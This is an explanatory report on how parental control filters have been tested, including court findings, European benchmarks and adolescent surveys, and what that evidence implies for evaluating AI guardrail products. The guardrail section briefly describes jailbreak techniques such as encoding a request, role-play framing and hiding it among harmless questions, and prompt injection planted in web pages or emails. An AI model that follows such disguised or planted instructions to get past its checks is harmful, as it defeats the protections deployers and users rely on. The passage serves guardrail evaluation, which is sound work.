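# Evidence on parental control software and what it implies for judging AI guardrail products

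## What parental controls and AI guardrails do

A parental control is software, or a setting, that lets an adult filter, limit or monitor a child's use of a device or online service. Families have been able to buy such software for decades. An AI guardrail is a newer product that checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and blocks or flags some of it. The guardrail is separate from the model, and its customers are mostly companies that build services on such models. In both markets, the buyer pays for software that sorts material into acceptable and unacceptable, largely for someone else's benefit.

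### Kinds of parental control

Parental control tools can block particular internet addresses, filter content, limit when and how long a child is online, and monitor what the child does there. This list comes from *Benchmarking of parental control tools for the online protection of children* (Vulcano, Angeletti and Croll, 2017), the final report of a testing programme for the European Commission. Many products combine several of these functions. Which ones a product can offer depends a good deal on where it runs.

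Some filters are run by the internet provider. In 2013 the British government persuaded the country's providers to ask every customer whether they wanted filtering. The government noted the following year that the filter would be preselected for new customers, so anyone who clicked "next" would have it on. *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) reports that BT, for instance, offered three levels. The light one covered pornography, drugs, dating, and hate and self-harm sites; the moderate one added gambling, weapons, nudity and social networking; the strict one added games, fashion, file-sharing and media streaming. A provider's filter covers every device on the home connection and needs no installation. It does not cover a phone that is using mobile data, though the mobile operator may have its own filter.

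Parental control software installed on a device, such as Norton Family, goes wherever the device goes. These products tend to do more than filter. *DNS Test* (2025), from the security-product testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists screen-time limits, location tracking, app management and social media monitoring among the usual extras. The weakness of this approach is that the child has the device and may be able to remove or bypass the software.

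A monitoring app can alert a parent to material without blocking it. Bark, an American product, connects to a child's accounts, scans them continuously and alerts the parent when it detects possible bullying, self-harm, predatory behaviour or about a dozen other problems. The child has already read or written the message by the time the alert arrives, so any protection has to come from what the parent does next.

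Finally, social media companies build supervision tools into their own platforms. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), a supervising parent can set time limits, schedule breaks and see whom a teenager has chatted with in the past seven days on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Tools like these use the company's own records of the account and show the parent nothing about what the teenager does elsewhere online.

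### How a filter decides

Before a browser can load a site, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Many filters block sites by interfering with this look-up. Liberato, Affinito and colleagues (2025), in *To Block Or Not To Block?*, recorded the traffic on both sides of three home routers and found that all three used this method, though each did it differently. On the TP-Link router, the parent enters up to 31 keywords, and the router drops any look-up for a domain name that contains one of them. The Netgear router checks the name against an online database and returns a dummy address if the database lists the site as sensitive. The ASUS router forwards every look-up to an outside service, Cloudflare for Families, which returns the unusable address 0.0.0.0 for the sites it blocks. Parents who buy the ASUS router may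 well not know that they are relying on Cloudflare to decide which sites to block.

Keyword filtering is simple but crude. The word "bet" catches many betting sites, but it would also catch any site with "alphabet" in its name and miss a casino with an invented brand name. Address lists avoid that problem, but they only cover sites that somebody has already found and categorised. The British providers bought their categories from other companies, with BT and Virgin Media using Nominum and Sky using Symantec. A list can also permit only approved sites, an arrangement that Vulcano and colleagues call a walled garden and that suits very young children.

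Filters that work through DNS also cannot block individual pages. The look-up contains only the name of the site, so the filter must block all of a large forum or none of it. As Liberato and colleagues explain, filtering by full web address is more precise, but encryption can hide the address. Blocking by numerical address is even less precise than DNS filtering, because many unrelated sites may share one address. Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of the traffic, is precise but takes a lot of computing power and intrudes on privacy.

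A content classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to judge whether text or an image belongs to some category, so it can handle a page or message that isn't on any list. The company Bark explains in *How does monitoring work?* that its system analyses whole conversations, not single words, that this makes the analysis slower, and that "no tool is 100% accurate". Most AI guardrails also use classifiers.

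### One prompt through an AI guardrail

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. A guardrail is added on top of that training, and the company that runs the chatbot (the deployer) may buy it from a firm other than the model's developer.

A customer might ask a hardware retailer's chatbot which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how one widely available product, from Amazon's cloud computing business, handles a prompt like this. The guardrail first checks the prompt against every policy the retailer has switched on, running the checks simultaneously to reduce delay. If the prompt breaks a policy, the customer receives a message that the retailer wrote in advance, and the system discards whatever the model was producing. If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer, and the guardrail checks that too.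 The second check is meant to catch dangerous answers that the model should have refused to give. Even an innocent question can draw one, and this customer may only want to know which products to store apart.

The retailer also chooses what happens when the guardrail detects harmful content. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions. The guardrail can block the text, replace personal details with a tag such as {EMAIL}, or only report the detection in a technical record called a trace, which lets a deployer test the settings before enforcing them. Other products add more checkpoints. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes checks on the documents a system retrieves, the course of a conversation and the model's use of outside tools, though input and output checks remain the most common.

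The guardrail described so far does content moderation, which means sorting text by the harm it involves. Detecting attempts to manipulate the model is a separate task. One such attempt is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of guardrails, tests moderation with 11 categories of harm and jailbreak detection with 13 attack techniques, using separate datasets for each. The techniques include encoding the request so that it looks like random characters, inventing a role-playing scenario in which it seems natural, and hiding it in a list of questions about topics such as cooking and gardening. A moderation filter that would recognise the plain request may well miss the disguised one. *BELLS-O* also tests for prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions inside something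 the model will read, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will obey them. A vendor's claim to stop 95 percent of "threats" therefore means little until the buyer knows which of these tasks the figure describes.

The filters come in two broad classes. Specialised guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are classifiers, usually small ones, that their developers trained only for safety detection. The other class consists of general models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, prompted to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. A deployer can change a general model's rules by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, but each check tends to take longer. Waibl and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between detection, cost and speed with two imaginary filters. One detects 95 percent of harmful items, costs a dollar per check and adds three seconds to every reply. The other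 detects 90 percent, costs a tenth of a cent and adds a tenth of a second. The second is clearly the better choice for a busy customer service line, despite its lower detection rate.

### Who buys, who is protected and who sees the failures

Parents buy parental controls to protect children, so Vulcano and colleagues call parents the direct users and children the indirect beneficiaries. This split affects who learns of a mistake. A child notices at once when a filter blocks a homework site and has every reason to complain, but if the filter lets pornography through, only the child knows, and may not mention it. If a monitoring app sends no alerts, the parent cannot tell whether nothing happened or the app missed something. The parent cannot inspect the product either, because most vendors advertise "content filtering" without specifying what they block or how, as Liberato and colleagues point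 out.

The buyer of an AI guardrail is the deployer. Those it may protect include the chatbot's users, outsiders whom a user might harm with the model's help, and the deployer itself, which wants to avoid bad publicity. A customer whose harmless question is blocked sees the refusal and may go elsewhere. When a harmful answer gets through, a user who wanted it won't complain. The deployer has one advantage over a parent in that it can usually keep transcripts. But the guardrail's log shows only what it detected, so someone has to review the unflagged conversations to find what it missed.

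By October 2026 parental controls and AI guardrails had begun to overlap, as chatbots acquired parental controls of their own. With Meta AI, the assistant built into Meta's apps, one company makes the model, filters its answers and decides what parents hear about. In April 2026 Meta began showing supervising parents the topics their teenager had raised with the assistant over the past week, such as health and wellbeing, and subtopics such as mental health. Parents see the topic even when Meta AI declined to answer, but they cannot read the conversations. On 5 October Meta extended this to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Later that month it extended its self-harm alerts to repeated searches on Facebook and conversations with Meta AI (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert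 parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes similar controls. A parent can set quiet hours, switch off features such as image generation and receive a notification in limited cases, for example when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. The parent cannot see the teenager's chats, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI then notifies the parent.

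### Counting a filter's mistakes

Testers of web filters and testers of guardrails do much the same thing. They assemble items that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the filter and count. Take an invented test with 100 harmful items and 900 harmless ones:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 | 855 | 900 |

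The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Under-blocking means letting harmful material through (the 10 items at the top), and over-blocking means blocking harmless material (the 45 below them). Those 45 mistakes are 5 percent of the harmless items but a third of the 135 items the filter flagged, so it matters which total a percentage is based on.

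Test accuracy here means how well a filter sorts a prepared set of labelled items, measured by the detection rate and the false-positive rate together. The percentage of items sorted correctly is not enough on its own. This filter sorts 945 of the 1,000 items correctly, or 94.5 percent, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 90 percent. The two rates also trade off against each other. Many classifiers produce a score, and the vendor or the buyer chooses the score above which the filter acts. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Where to set it depends partly on values. Vulcano and colleagues suggest that the parent of a young child may accept a lot of over-blocking in return for strong filtering, while the parent of a teenager may accept more under-blocking in return for wider access.

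### Three separate questions

A laboratory can determine whether the filter sorts test items correctly by using a table like the one above, without involving children or chatbot users. The result covers only the items, settings and product version tested.

Whether a filter works as installed depends on the people who set it up and the people who want to be rid of it. Vulcano and colleagues tested this separately from filtering performance. One set of tests checked whether an ordinary parent could install and configure a tool, and another checked whether a teenager could get round it, for instance by opening a banned page through a translation service or changing the computer's clock to defeat a time limit. An earlier European project had found that filters often fell short of their potential because they were hard to use. Guardrails can also be set up badly. A deployer may check prompts but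 forget to check answers, or leave the product in the mode that reports harmful text without blocking it.

The protective effect is the reduction in harm or exposure that a product causes among the people it is meant to protect, and it can differ greatly from what test scores suggest. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of pornographic sites. An eight-year-old who mistypes an address will probably run into the filter, but a fifteen-year-old who is looking for pornography needs only one site from the remaining 10 percent, or a friend's phone. Someone whom a guardrail turns away can likewise try another chatbot or a search engine. Exposure is also not the same as harm, so people who see less of the material may not be better off. To measure a protective effect, researchers have to compare people who have the product with similar people who don't, ideally assigned at random, and record what happens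 to both groups rather than just count the items the filter flagged.

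## How accurately web filters block in tests

For more than two decades, researchers have tested web filters on prepared lists of pages and counted the mistakes. In many of these tests, a good filter blocked at least nine in ten pornographic pages in English. Filters did worse on other harmful material, in other languages and on anything posted by users. The filters that blocked the most harmful pages also tended to block more harmless ones. Most of the figures are old, and few describe a product that a parent could buy today.

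### Stricter settings and lost health pages

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required American schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to filter out pornography. By late 2002, 73 percent of schools had filters, according to PBS (2002). The Advocate's *Study* (2002) cites a survey in which 44 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds had looked up topics such as pregnancy, birth control and HIV online. A filter that confused sexual health with pornography could therefore block health information that many teenagers were looking for.

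Richardson and Resnick, in *See No Evil*, measured how often this happened. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, commissioned the work, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the results in December 2002. The researchers imitated a teenager's searches on 24 health topics, collecting about 3,000 health sites, and ran separate searches that yielded about 500 pornographic ones. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, as California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* describes, at three levels of strictness. These were the average results:

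| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. Suppose a school's pupils try to open 1,000 pornographic sites and 1,000 health sites. Moving from the mildest setting to the intermediate one blocks another 30 pornographic sites and 36 health sites, which some schools might accept. Moving from the intermediate setting to the strictest blocks only 10 more pornographic sites but another 190 health sites. A likely reason is that stricter settings mostly switch on extra categories, as BT's do, and few of the pages in those categories are pornographic.

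The averages also don't show which sites were wrongly blocked. Even at the mildest setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms" and "gay". The Advocate reports that the blocked pages included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one on birth control from the US Food and Drug Administration. A decade later, news outlets found that British internet providers' newly introduced filters were blocking sexual health advice, charities and addiction-support sites. Teenagers wondering whether they are gay or have an infection may be the least willing to ask a parent or teacher to unblock a page.

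The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003) tested school filters on pages about curriculum topics and found that they blocked at least one page inappropriately for every page they blocked as advertised. This result is compatible with an over-blocking rate of 1 or 2 percent, although it sounds much worse. If 100 of 10,000 pages are pornographic, a filter with the average rates for the mildest setting in the table blocks 87 of them, along with about 139 of the other 9,900. EFF's result also depends partly on its judgement of what schools should block, because it counted some correctly categorised pages as mistakes when it thought they did not merit blocking.

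### What the American courts found

The strongest official endorsement of filters came from a censorship dispute. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA) would have made it a crime for commercial websites to make sexually explicit material that was "harmful to minors" available to anyone under 17. A site could defend itself by showing that it had restricted access, for instance by requiring a credit card. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on free speech grounds, along with publishers including sexual health sites and a gay newspaper. The government could not defend such a law if a less restrictive measure would protect children at least as well, and filtering software was the obvious candidate. The ACLU therefore argued that filters worked, while the government argued that they did not work well enough.

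In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that filters restrict speech where it is received and not at its source, so they don't limit what adults without a filter can see. He thought filters might well be more effective than the law, since they can block foreign pornography that an American law cannot reach. Kennedy accepted that filters block some harmless material and miss some that is harmful to children, but the government had to prove them less effective than the law and had not done so. The Court sent the case back for a trial with up-to-date evidence.

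In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007), Judge Lowell Reed found that "filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material". He took the figure from Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, but he also had other evidence of high blocking rates. In tests by *Consumer Reports*, the weakest product blocked 88% of pornography. In a study for Australian authorities, the filter from the internet provider AOL blocked close to 100% of pornography and erotica on its setting for under-12s and about 90% on its setting for ages 13 to 15. The stricter setting blocked noticeably more in this study, unlike in the American health study.

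The government's own experts, Paul Mewett and Philip Stark, provided the most detailed evidence. They collected pages in three ways and recorded how much each filter blocked:

| Where the pages came from | Explicit pages blocked by AOL | Other pages blocked by AOL | Explicit pages blocked by other filters | Other pages blocked by other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the most popular searches | 98.7% | 19.6% | 87.4–98.6% | 2.9–32.8% |
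| Results of a random sample of searches | 93.8% | 12.5% | 56.6–90% | 0–20.7% |
| Random pages from search engines' indexes | 91.1–91.4% | 22.3–23.6% | 39.8–87.6% | 0.4–21.9% |

Most of the filters matched or beat Cranor's 95 percent on popular searches, but none did on random pages, where the worst missed three in five explicit pages. Filter companies check the most popular sites first because children are most likely to find those, and Reed accepted this as a reason to give popular pages more weight. That seems right for a child who stumbles on pornography, but less so for one who keeps looking after the first few results are blocked.

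Reed refused to rely on the government's over-blocking figures. Mewett had tested AOL's filter on its "mature teen" setting, which also blocks violent material, but counted any blocked page that was not sexually explicit as an error, even if the filter had correctly blocked it for violence. Reed's objection is sound, and it applies to any test whose labels do not match what the product was set to block. But Reed had another study that put over-blocking by three products at roughly 5 to 11 percent. He considered over-blocking the lesser problem in this case, partly because a parent can add a wrongly blocked site to the permitted list.

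The court had to compare the effectiveness of filters with that of COPA, which had serious limits. About half of sexually explicit websites were foreign, the law did not cover email, chat or file-sharing, and credit cards could not establish a visitor's age. Reed concluded that "all but the worst performing filters are far more effective than COPA". He permanently barred the government from enforcing the law, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

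The accuracy evidence showed whether a filter sorts test pages correctly, which is the first of three questions about filters. Reed also made findings on the second, whether filters work as installed. He accepted that a typical parent could set one up in ten or fifteen minutes and that children would find it difficult to get around, but he relied on experts, company witnesses and surveys such as AOL's, in which 85 percent of parents were highly satisfied. The third question, whether filters protect children, remained open. The studies he cited on blocking rates counted pages, and none of them compared what children with and without filters had seen.

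### The Australian tests

Australia's government was considering having internet providers filter the web for the whole country, a more ambitious plan than voluntary filters at home. In June 2007 the communications minister directed the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, to test whether this was feasible. *Closed environment testing of ISP-level internet content filtering* gives the results of the trial, which took place in 2008 on a laboratory network without real customers.

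The test covered six products, which the regulator did not name. According to *EFA says filtering trial a failure*, by the online freedom campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, they let through 2 to 13 percent of the material they should have blocked and wrongly blocked roughly 1 to 8 percent of harmless material. The best of them would have satisfied Judge Reed, but the group called the trial a failure. A family can turn off a filter that makes too many mistakes, but under a compulsory national system, wrongly blocking even 1 percent of harmless pages would make a very large number of them unavailable to everyone.

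The trial also measured how much each filter slowed the network, which most filter tests do not measure. One of the six products slowed it by 2 percent, and the others slowed it by between 21 and 86 percent. The most accurate filters were often the slowest. One product reduced speed by 22 percent even when it was not filtering.

In a later pilot with real internet providers, six of them filtered categories of content beyond the regulator's blacklist. They scored between 78 and 84 percent against a list compiled by the testing company Enex TestLab. Computerworld's *Mandatory ISP-level filtering report released* quotes the pilot report as calling this an improvement on Enex's earlier tests, although the scores were lower than those from the 2008 laboratory testing. The pilot used a different list and a wider range of content, so comparing the scores cannot show whether filters had become better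 or worse.

### Europe's SIP-Bench series

The European Commission avoided some of this confusion by paying for repeated tests under one programme, SIP-Bench, named after the Safer Internet Programme that funded it. In the first series, completed in 2008, 140 parents and teachers helped assess 26 tools. *Filtering improved* (Collier, 2009) reported that accuracy had risen over the three years, although seven products had achieved this by blocking more harmful and harmless material alike.

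The second series began publishing results in January 2011 and covered 26 tools for computers, three for game consoles and two for mobile phones. The main finding, according to Silicon Republic's *EU reveals parental software can't block Web 2.0 content* (2011), was that 84 percent of parental software blocked access to certain websites. That is a percentage of products, not of pages, though it is easily mistaken for a detection rate. iTnews' *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests* reported that every computer tool missed more than 20 percent of the harmful content.

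The third series, by Vulcano and colleagues, had the most careful design. They tested about 25 tools in each of four rounds between 2013 and 2016, including Norton, Net Nanny, Qustodio and Kaspersky. The test set contained 4,000 items in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. A third were pornographic, a third were harmful in other ways (violence, racism, drugs, self-harm and gambling) and a third were harmless. They chose harmless items, such as sex education, histories of genocide and news reports on terrorism, for their resemblance to the harmful ones. Forty percent of all the items came from blogs, forums, social networks and other sites with user-generated content.

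Websites change from day to day, which could give one filter an easier test than another, so the testers copied the pages onto their own servers to build a "closed internet". When a script requested a page, the server supplied the copy under its original address, and the filter either blocked it or let it through. The script recorded the result and compared it with the page's label, and the testers checked a sample of the results by hand. They used each tool's default configuration and judged the tool separately for children up to 12 and for teenagers. For each new round, they replaced the pornographic and user-generated items and kept most of the others.

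Vulcano and colleagues combined under-blocking and over-blocking into a score from 0 to 4. A tool that did worse than chance scored 0, while 2 meant "fair" and 3 meant "good". No tool scored above 2.5 in any of the four rounds. Filters with little over-blocking had a lot of under-blocking, and vice versa. Two filters with opposite faults can get the same combined score, although one might suit a six-year-old and the other a sixteen-year-old.

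Desktop filters' average score for the younger age group rose from about 1.3 in the first round to about 2.0 in the last, which was still only "fair". All five desktop products with scores in both rounds improved, with McAfee rising from 1.0 to 2.0 and Norton from 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the change may come from the new test items. The testers concluded that there had been no major improvement over the period, which seems slightly at odds with these scores.

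The filters worked better on pornography than on the other kinds of harm, and better in English than in the other languages. They did worst on user-generated content, and every tool failed the additional tests of filtering on social media and similar sites. This was a serious limitation by 2016, because children were spending more of their time on such platforms and less on the ordinary websites that filters had been built to sort.

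These differences explain much of why Reed found filters effective while Vulcano and colleagues rated their effectiveness "low". Reed's 95 percent was for sexually explicit material alone. SIP-Bench also covered the subjects, languages and types of site on which filters were weak, and lowered their scores for blocking harmless pages that were chosen to be confusing. The European testers were also less impressed by the tools' safeguards against bypassing, since they could uninstall some tools without a password and get past others by opening banned pages through a translation site.

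### Tests of products on sale in 2025 and 2026

No current public test appears to match SIP-Bench in covering many products, several languages and several kinds of harm over repeated rounds. Current tests are a mix of commercial certification and one-off academic studies.

The laboratory AV-Comparatives certifies parental controls for Windows on 1,000 test cases. Its *Parental Control Review 2025* (2025) requires a product to block at least 95 percent of pornographic websites, produce no false alarms on child-friendly websites and have no severe unresolved bugs. *Parental Control Review 2024* (2024) required products to block 98 percent of pornographic websites. Both reviews cover Kaspersky Safe Kids. Vendors apply for the certificate, so the reviews leave out products whose makers did not enter. The false-alarm test also looks easier than the European one, because filters don't usually make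 mistakes on child-friendly sites. A product that blocked a lot of sexual health advice for teenagers might still pass.

Another laboratory, AV-TEST, certified the same Kaspersky product in 2026. *Kaspersky Safe Kids Parental Control Test 2026* (2026) reports strong blocking and a low over-blocking rate with minor room for improvement. Kaspersky's products were taking part for the ninth time, and AV-TEST lists the 2022 and 2023 rounds under "commissioned tests". AV-Comparatives compared several DNS filters in 2025 at the request of two computer magazines, but tested them only on adult websites.

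The academic tests are broader and much less reassuring. Liberato and colleagues tested seven products, including routers, DNS services and software, on a large set of domains, and report that some failed to block up to 96 percent of the sensitive ones. The ASUS router let through over 95 percent of gambling sites, although a figure like that partly reflects which categories the product is meant to cover, a problem Reed identified in 2007. Netgear's results are harder to excuse, because a third of the domains it blocked on its "Adult" setting were accessible on the supposedly stricter "Child" setting.

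*Technical Evaluation of Android Parental Control Tools and PDNS Filtering Services* reports a Chilean test of popular Android tools and DNS filters on 1,427 websites. Google Family Link and Kaspersky performed well even under adverse conditions, while other tools failed to provide basic protection despite being popular or recommended by a Chilean internet provider. The gap between good and bad products still seems wide, and popularity is a poor guide to quality. A parent in Warsaw who wants to know which filter best blocks self-harm material in Polish would find little more recent than the SIP-Bench results from 2016.

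## Whether adolescents with filters see less harmful material

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study whether filters reduce children's exposure to harmful material, which blocking rates don't measure. They ask parents whether they use a filter and children what they have seen online, then compare families with and without filters. American surveys from 1999 and 2005 found some evidence that filters reduce this exposure, as did a large European survey from 2010, although the difference there was small. Two British studies, with data from 2015 and 2018, found no benefit. Families in all these surveys chose whether to use a filter, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

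### American surveys before the smartphone

Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003), in *The Exposure of Youth to Unwanted Sexual Material on the Internet*, reported telephone interviews with 1,501 regular internet users aged 10 to 17 and their caretakers, from households contacted in 1999. A quarter of the young people had come across unwanted sexual pictures in the past year, mostly while searching or browsing. About a quarter of those said it had left them very or extremely upset.

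Mitchell and colleagues found that filters were associated with less unwanted exposure when young people reported whether their home had one, but not when parents did. Of the young people who had come across such pictures, 17 percent said their home had a filter, compared with 24 percent of those who had not. After the researchers adjusted for age, internet habits and other differences, young people who reported a filter had 40 percent lower odds of unwanted exposure. Parents, however, reported filters in 23 percent of homes whether or not their child had come across such pictures.

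Parents' and children's answers about whether the home had a filter correlated at only 0.43 (perfect agreement would be 1). The children may have known better what was running on the computer they used. A filter may also work partly by deterring children who know about it. Either way, some families must have been put in the wrong group, which tends to make a real difference look smaller. If parents and children were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, a correlation of 0.43 implies that the apparent gap would be about two-thirds of the true one.

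Another problem is that the researchers knew whether a family had used a filter and whether the child had seen sexual pictures during the year, but not which came first. A mother who finds pornography on the family computer in March and installs a filter in April will appear in the data as a parent whose filter failed. One finding suggests that this sort of thing happened. Parents who checked the browser's history were more likely to have a child who had come across sexual pictures. It is hard to see how checking could have caused that, and it seems more likely that these parents had already found something or had children who took more risks.

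The most favourable result for filters comes from the same research group's next survey, which covered 800 households in the spring of 2005. Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations Between Blocking, Monitoring, and Filtering Software on the Home Computer*, found that 43 percent of young people in homes without preventive software had unwanted exposure to sexual material, compared with 25 percent in homes with filtering, blocking or monitoring software. After adjustment for other differences, the software was associated with 65 percent lower odds of exposure. Odds fall faster than percentages when exposure is this common, so the drop from 43 to 25 percent gives a better idea of the size of the difference.

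One likely reason for the strong result is that Ybarra and colleagues asked about the home computer, where the software was running. They would not have counted a child who saw the same material at a friend's house. In 2005 children probably also used the internet mostly on the home computer, which is no longer true of teenagers with phones. The link held for children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 15 but was not statistically significant at 16 and 17.

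The result is harder to interpret because young people in homes with only pop-up or spam blockers also did better, with 32 percent exposed and 59 percent lower odds of exposure after adjustment. These tools do not try to recognise sexual content in general. Perhaps pop-ups and junk email caused a lot of the unwanted exposure at the time, so blocking them helped. Or perhaps parents who install any protective software also do other things that keep their children away from such material, and those things reduced the exposure.

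Families with filters differed from other families. American parents were more likely to adopt a filter if their child was under 16, if they worried a lot about sexual material online, or if they knew more about what their child did online. The age difference makes filters look more effective than they are, because younger children see less sexual material anyway. Parents' worry could make filters look less effective than they are, if parents have good reason to worry. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that researchers measured.

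Using the 2005 data, Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2007) found in *Unwanted and wanted exposure to online pornography in a national sample* that young people with filtering and blocking software had lower odds of seeking out pornography as well as finding it. The software may have hindered them, or parents with compliant children may be more willing to install it. Finkelhor, who worked on all three of these papers, cautioned that "the exposure rate is far from zero" and recommended combining several approaches (Newswise, *Filtering and blocking software reduces exposure of youth to unwanted explicit content*).

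### Seven unpleasant experiences in Britain

By 2015 Britain's largest internet providers were offering filters to every household, which made Britain a good place to look for an effect. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) used interviews that the communications regulator Ofcom had conducted in 2015. The interviewers visited 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and spoke separately to a caregiver of each. Of the caregivers, 115 said they used their broadband provider's filter, 277 said they did not and 123 did not know.

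The interviewers asked the adolescents about seven kinds of unpleasant experience in the past year. They asked whether anyone had impersonated them online, used their password to get at their information, cheated them out of money, or pressured them to send photos or personal details. They also asked whether a stranger had contacted them wanting to be friends, and whether they had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, or something frightening. Przybylski and Nash, of the University of Oxford, expected fewer such experiences in homes with filters but found more. Among adolescents with usable answers, 24 of the 108 with a filter (22 percent) reported at least one of the seven, compared with 38 of the 264 without one (14 percent).

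This difference was not statistically significant, but that alone does not show that filters make no difference. The researchers therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of "no difference" means the data are three times as probable if filter use is unrelated to the experience as if the two are related. The researchers treated factors of 3 or more as support for a hypothesis and factors close to 1 as inconclusive. Their main comparisons all leaned towards no difference, with factors from 1.44 for having had any of the seven experiences to 12.29 for impersonation.

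These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Beside the 12.29, the paper repeats the counts for "any experience", apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check the figure. The next highest, 10.98, concerns being cheated out of money, which had happened to three adolescents in each group. Six cases are too few to show much about whether filters prevent fraud. The factor is high partly because the alternative hypothesis in a standard test like this one allows for differences of every size, including enormous ones. When the true difference is small, "no difference" can easily predict the data better than such a broad alternative.

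The sample was also too small to detect even a large benefit reliably. About 14.5 percent of all the adolescents had at least one unpleasant experience. At that level of risk, with groups of 115 and 277, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends nearly eight percentage points either way. A filter that halved the risk would lower it by about seven points, and a study of this size would miss that effect roughly half the time. However, the researchers found that a larger share of adolescents had bad experiences in homes with filters. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about one point fewer to 17 points more, so chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. The interval doesn't account for parents who turn on a filter because something has gone wrong.

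A more basic objection is that a provider's filter, which blocks categories of website, is not designed to prevent most of the seven experiences. It cannot stop a classmate from guessing a password, and it stops strangers from sending friend requests only if the parent has blocked social networks altogether. The question about uncomfortable sexual material was closest to a filter's purpose, but only ten adolescents answered yes, five in each group. Some families who answered "no" about their provider's filter may have had filtering software on their devices, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

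Some of the unpleasant experiences may have happened away from home. Przybylski and Nash anticipated this objection and argued that a policy built around household filters is still ineffective if adolescents have these experiences elsewhere. This seems right for policy. A parent wants to know whether the child is better off overall, and a filter that moves the problem to a friend's phone has not achieved much. But their argument leaves open whether the filter worked at home, which matters to a parent choosing one for a seven-year-old who goes online nowhere else.

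The researchers had also predicted that filters would help less if the adolescent knew how to switch them off. They found no sign of this, but only a dozen adolescents in the analysis had a filter at home and knew how to switch it off.

### The number needed to filter

The following year Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, studied exposure to the material that filters are mainly meant to block. They first analysed a 2010 survey covering 24 European countries and Turkey, with usable data on 13,176 children aged 11 to 16 and their parents. The children wrote their answers to the sensitive questions on paper and sealed them in an envelope, so they had less reason to hide things than adolescents talking to an interviewer.

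The researchers adapted a measure from medicine to judge whether a difference was big enough to matter. In medicine, the number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more to benefit. The number needed to filter is the number of households that must use a filter for one more child to avoid exposure. It equals one divided by the absolute risk reduction, which is the difference between the two groups' risks.

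In homes without filters, 2,240 of 9,671 children (23.2 percent) had seen some kind of sexual material online in the past year. In homes with filters, 505 of 3,063 (16.5 percent) had. The difference is 6.7 percentage points, or 0.067, and one divided by 0.067 is 15. If filters caused the whole difference, then, 15 households would have to use one for a year to spare one child. The confidence interval runs from 12 to 20 households. The results for the separate kinds of material were as follows:

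| Material seen in the past year | Without a filter | With a filter | Households per child spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 |
| Sex in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 |

Przybylski and Nash followed a rule of thumb from clinical research and considered filters worthwhile if fewer than 10 households had to use them to protect one adolescent. They concluded that the benefit was too small to be practically significant. The same calculation with the raw figures from the 2005 American survey gives about six households, which would have met their threshold.

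The measure is useful because it shows the effect in absolute numbers, but it depends heavily on how common the problem is. Violent pornography has by far the worst figure in the table, at 77 households, even though its proportional reduction, 35 percent, was the largest of any category. The figure is high because few children had seen violent pornography in the first place. The cut-off of 10 is also fairly arbitrary. Fifteen households per child might be acceptable if the filter is free and rarely blocks anything useful, but might not be if it keeps a gay teenager away from health advice.

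The researchers also reported that filter use accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variation in whether children had seen sexual material. This small figure describes the same data as "29 percent fewer children had seen it". Even a useful protective measure often explains little of the variation in an outcome with many causes.

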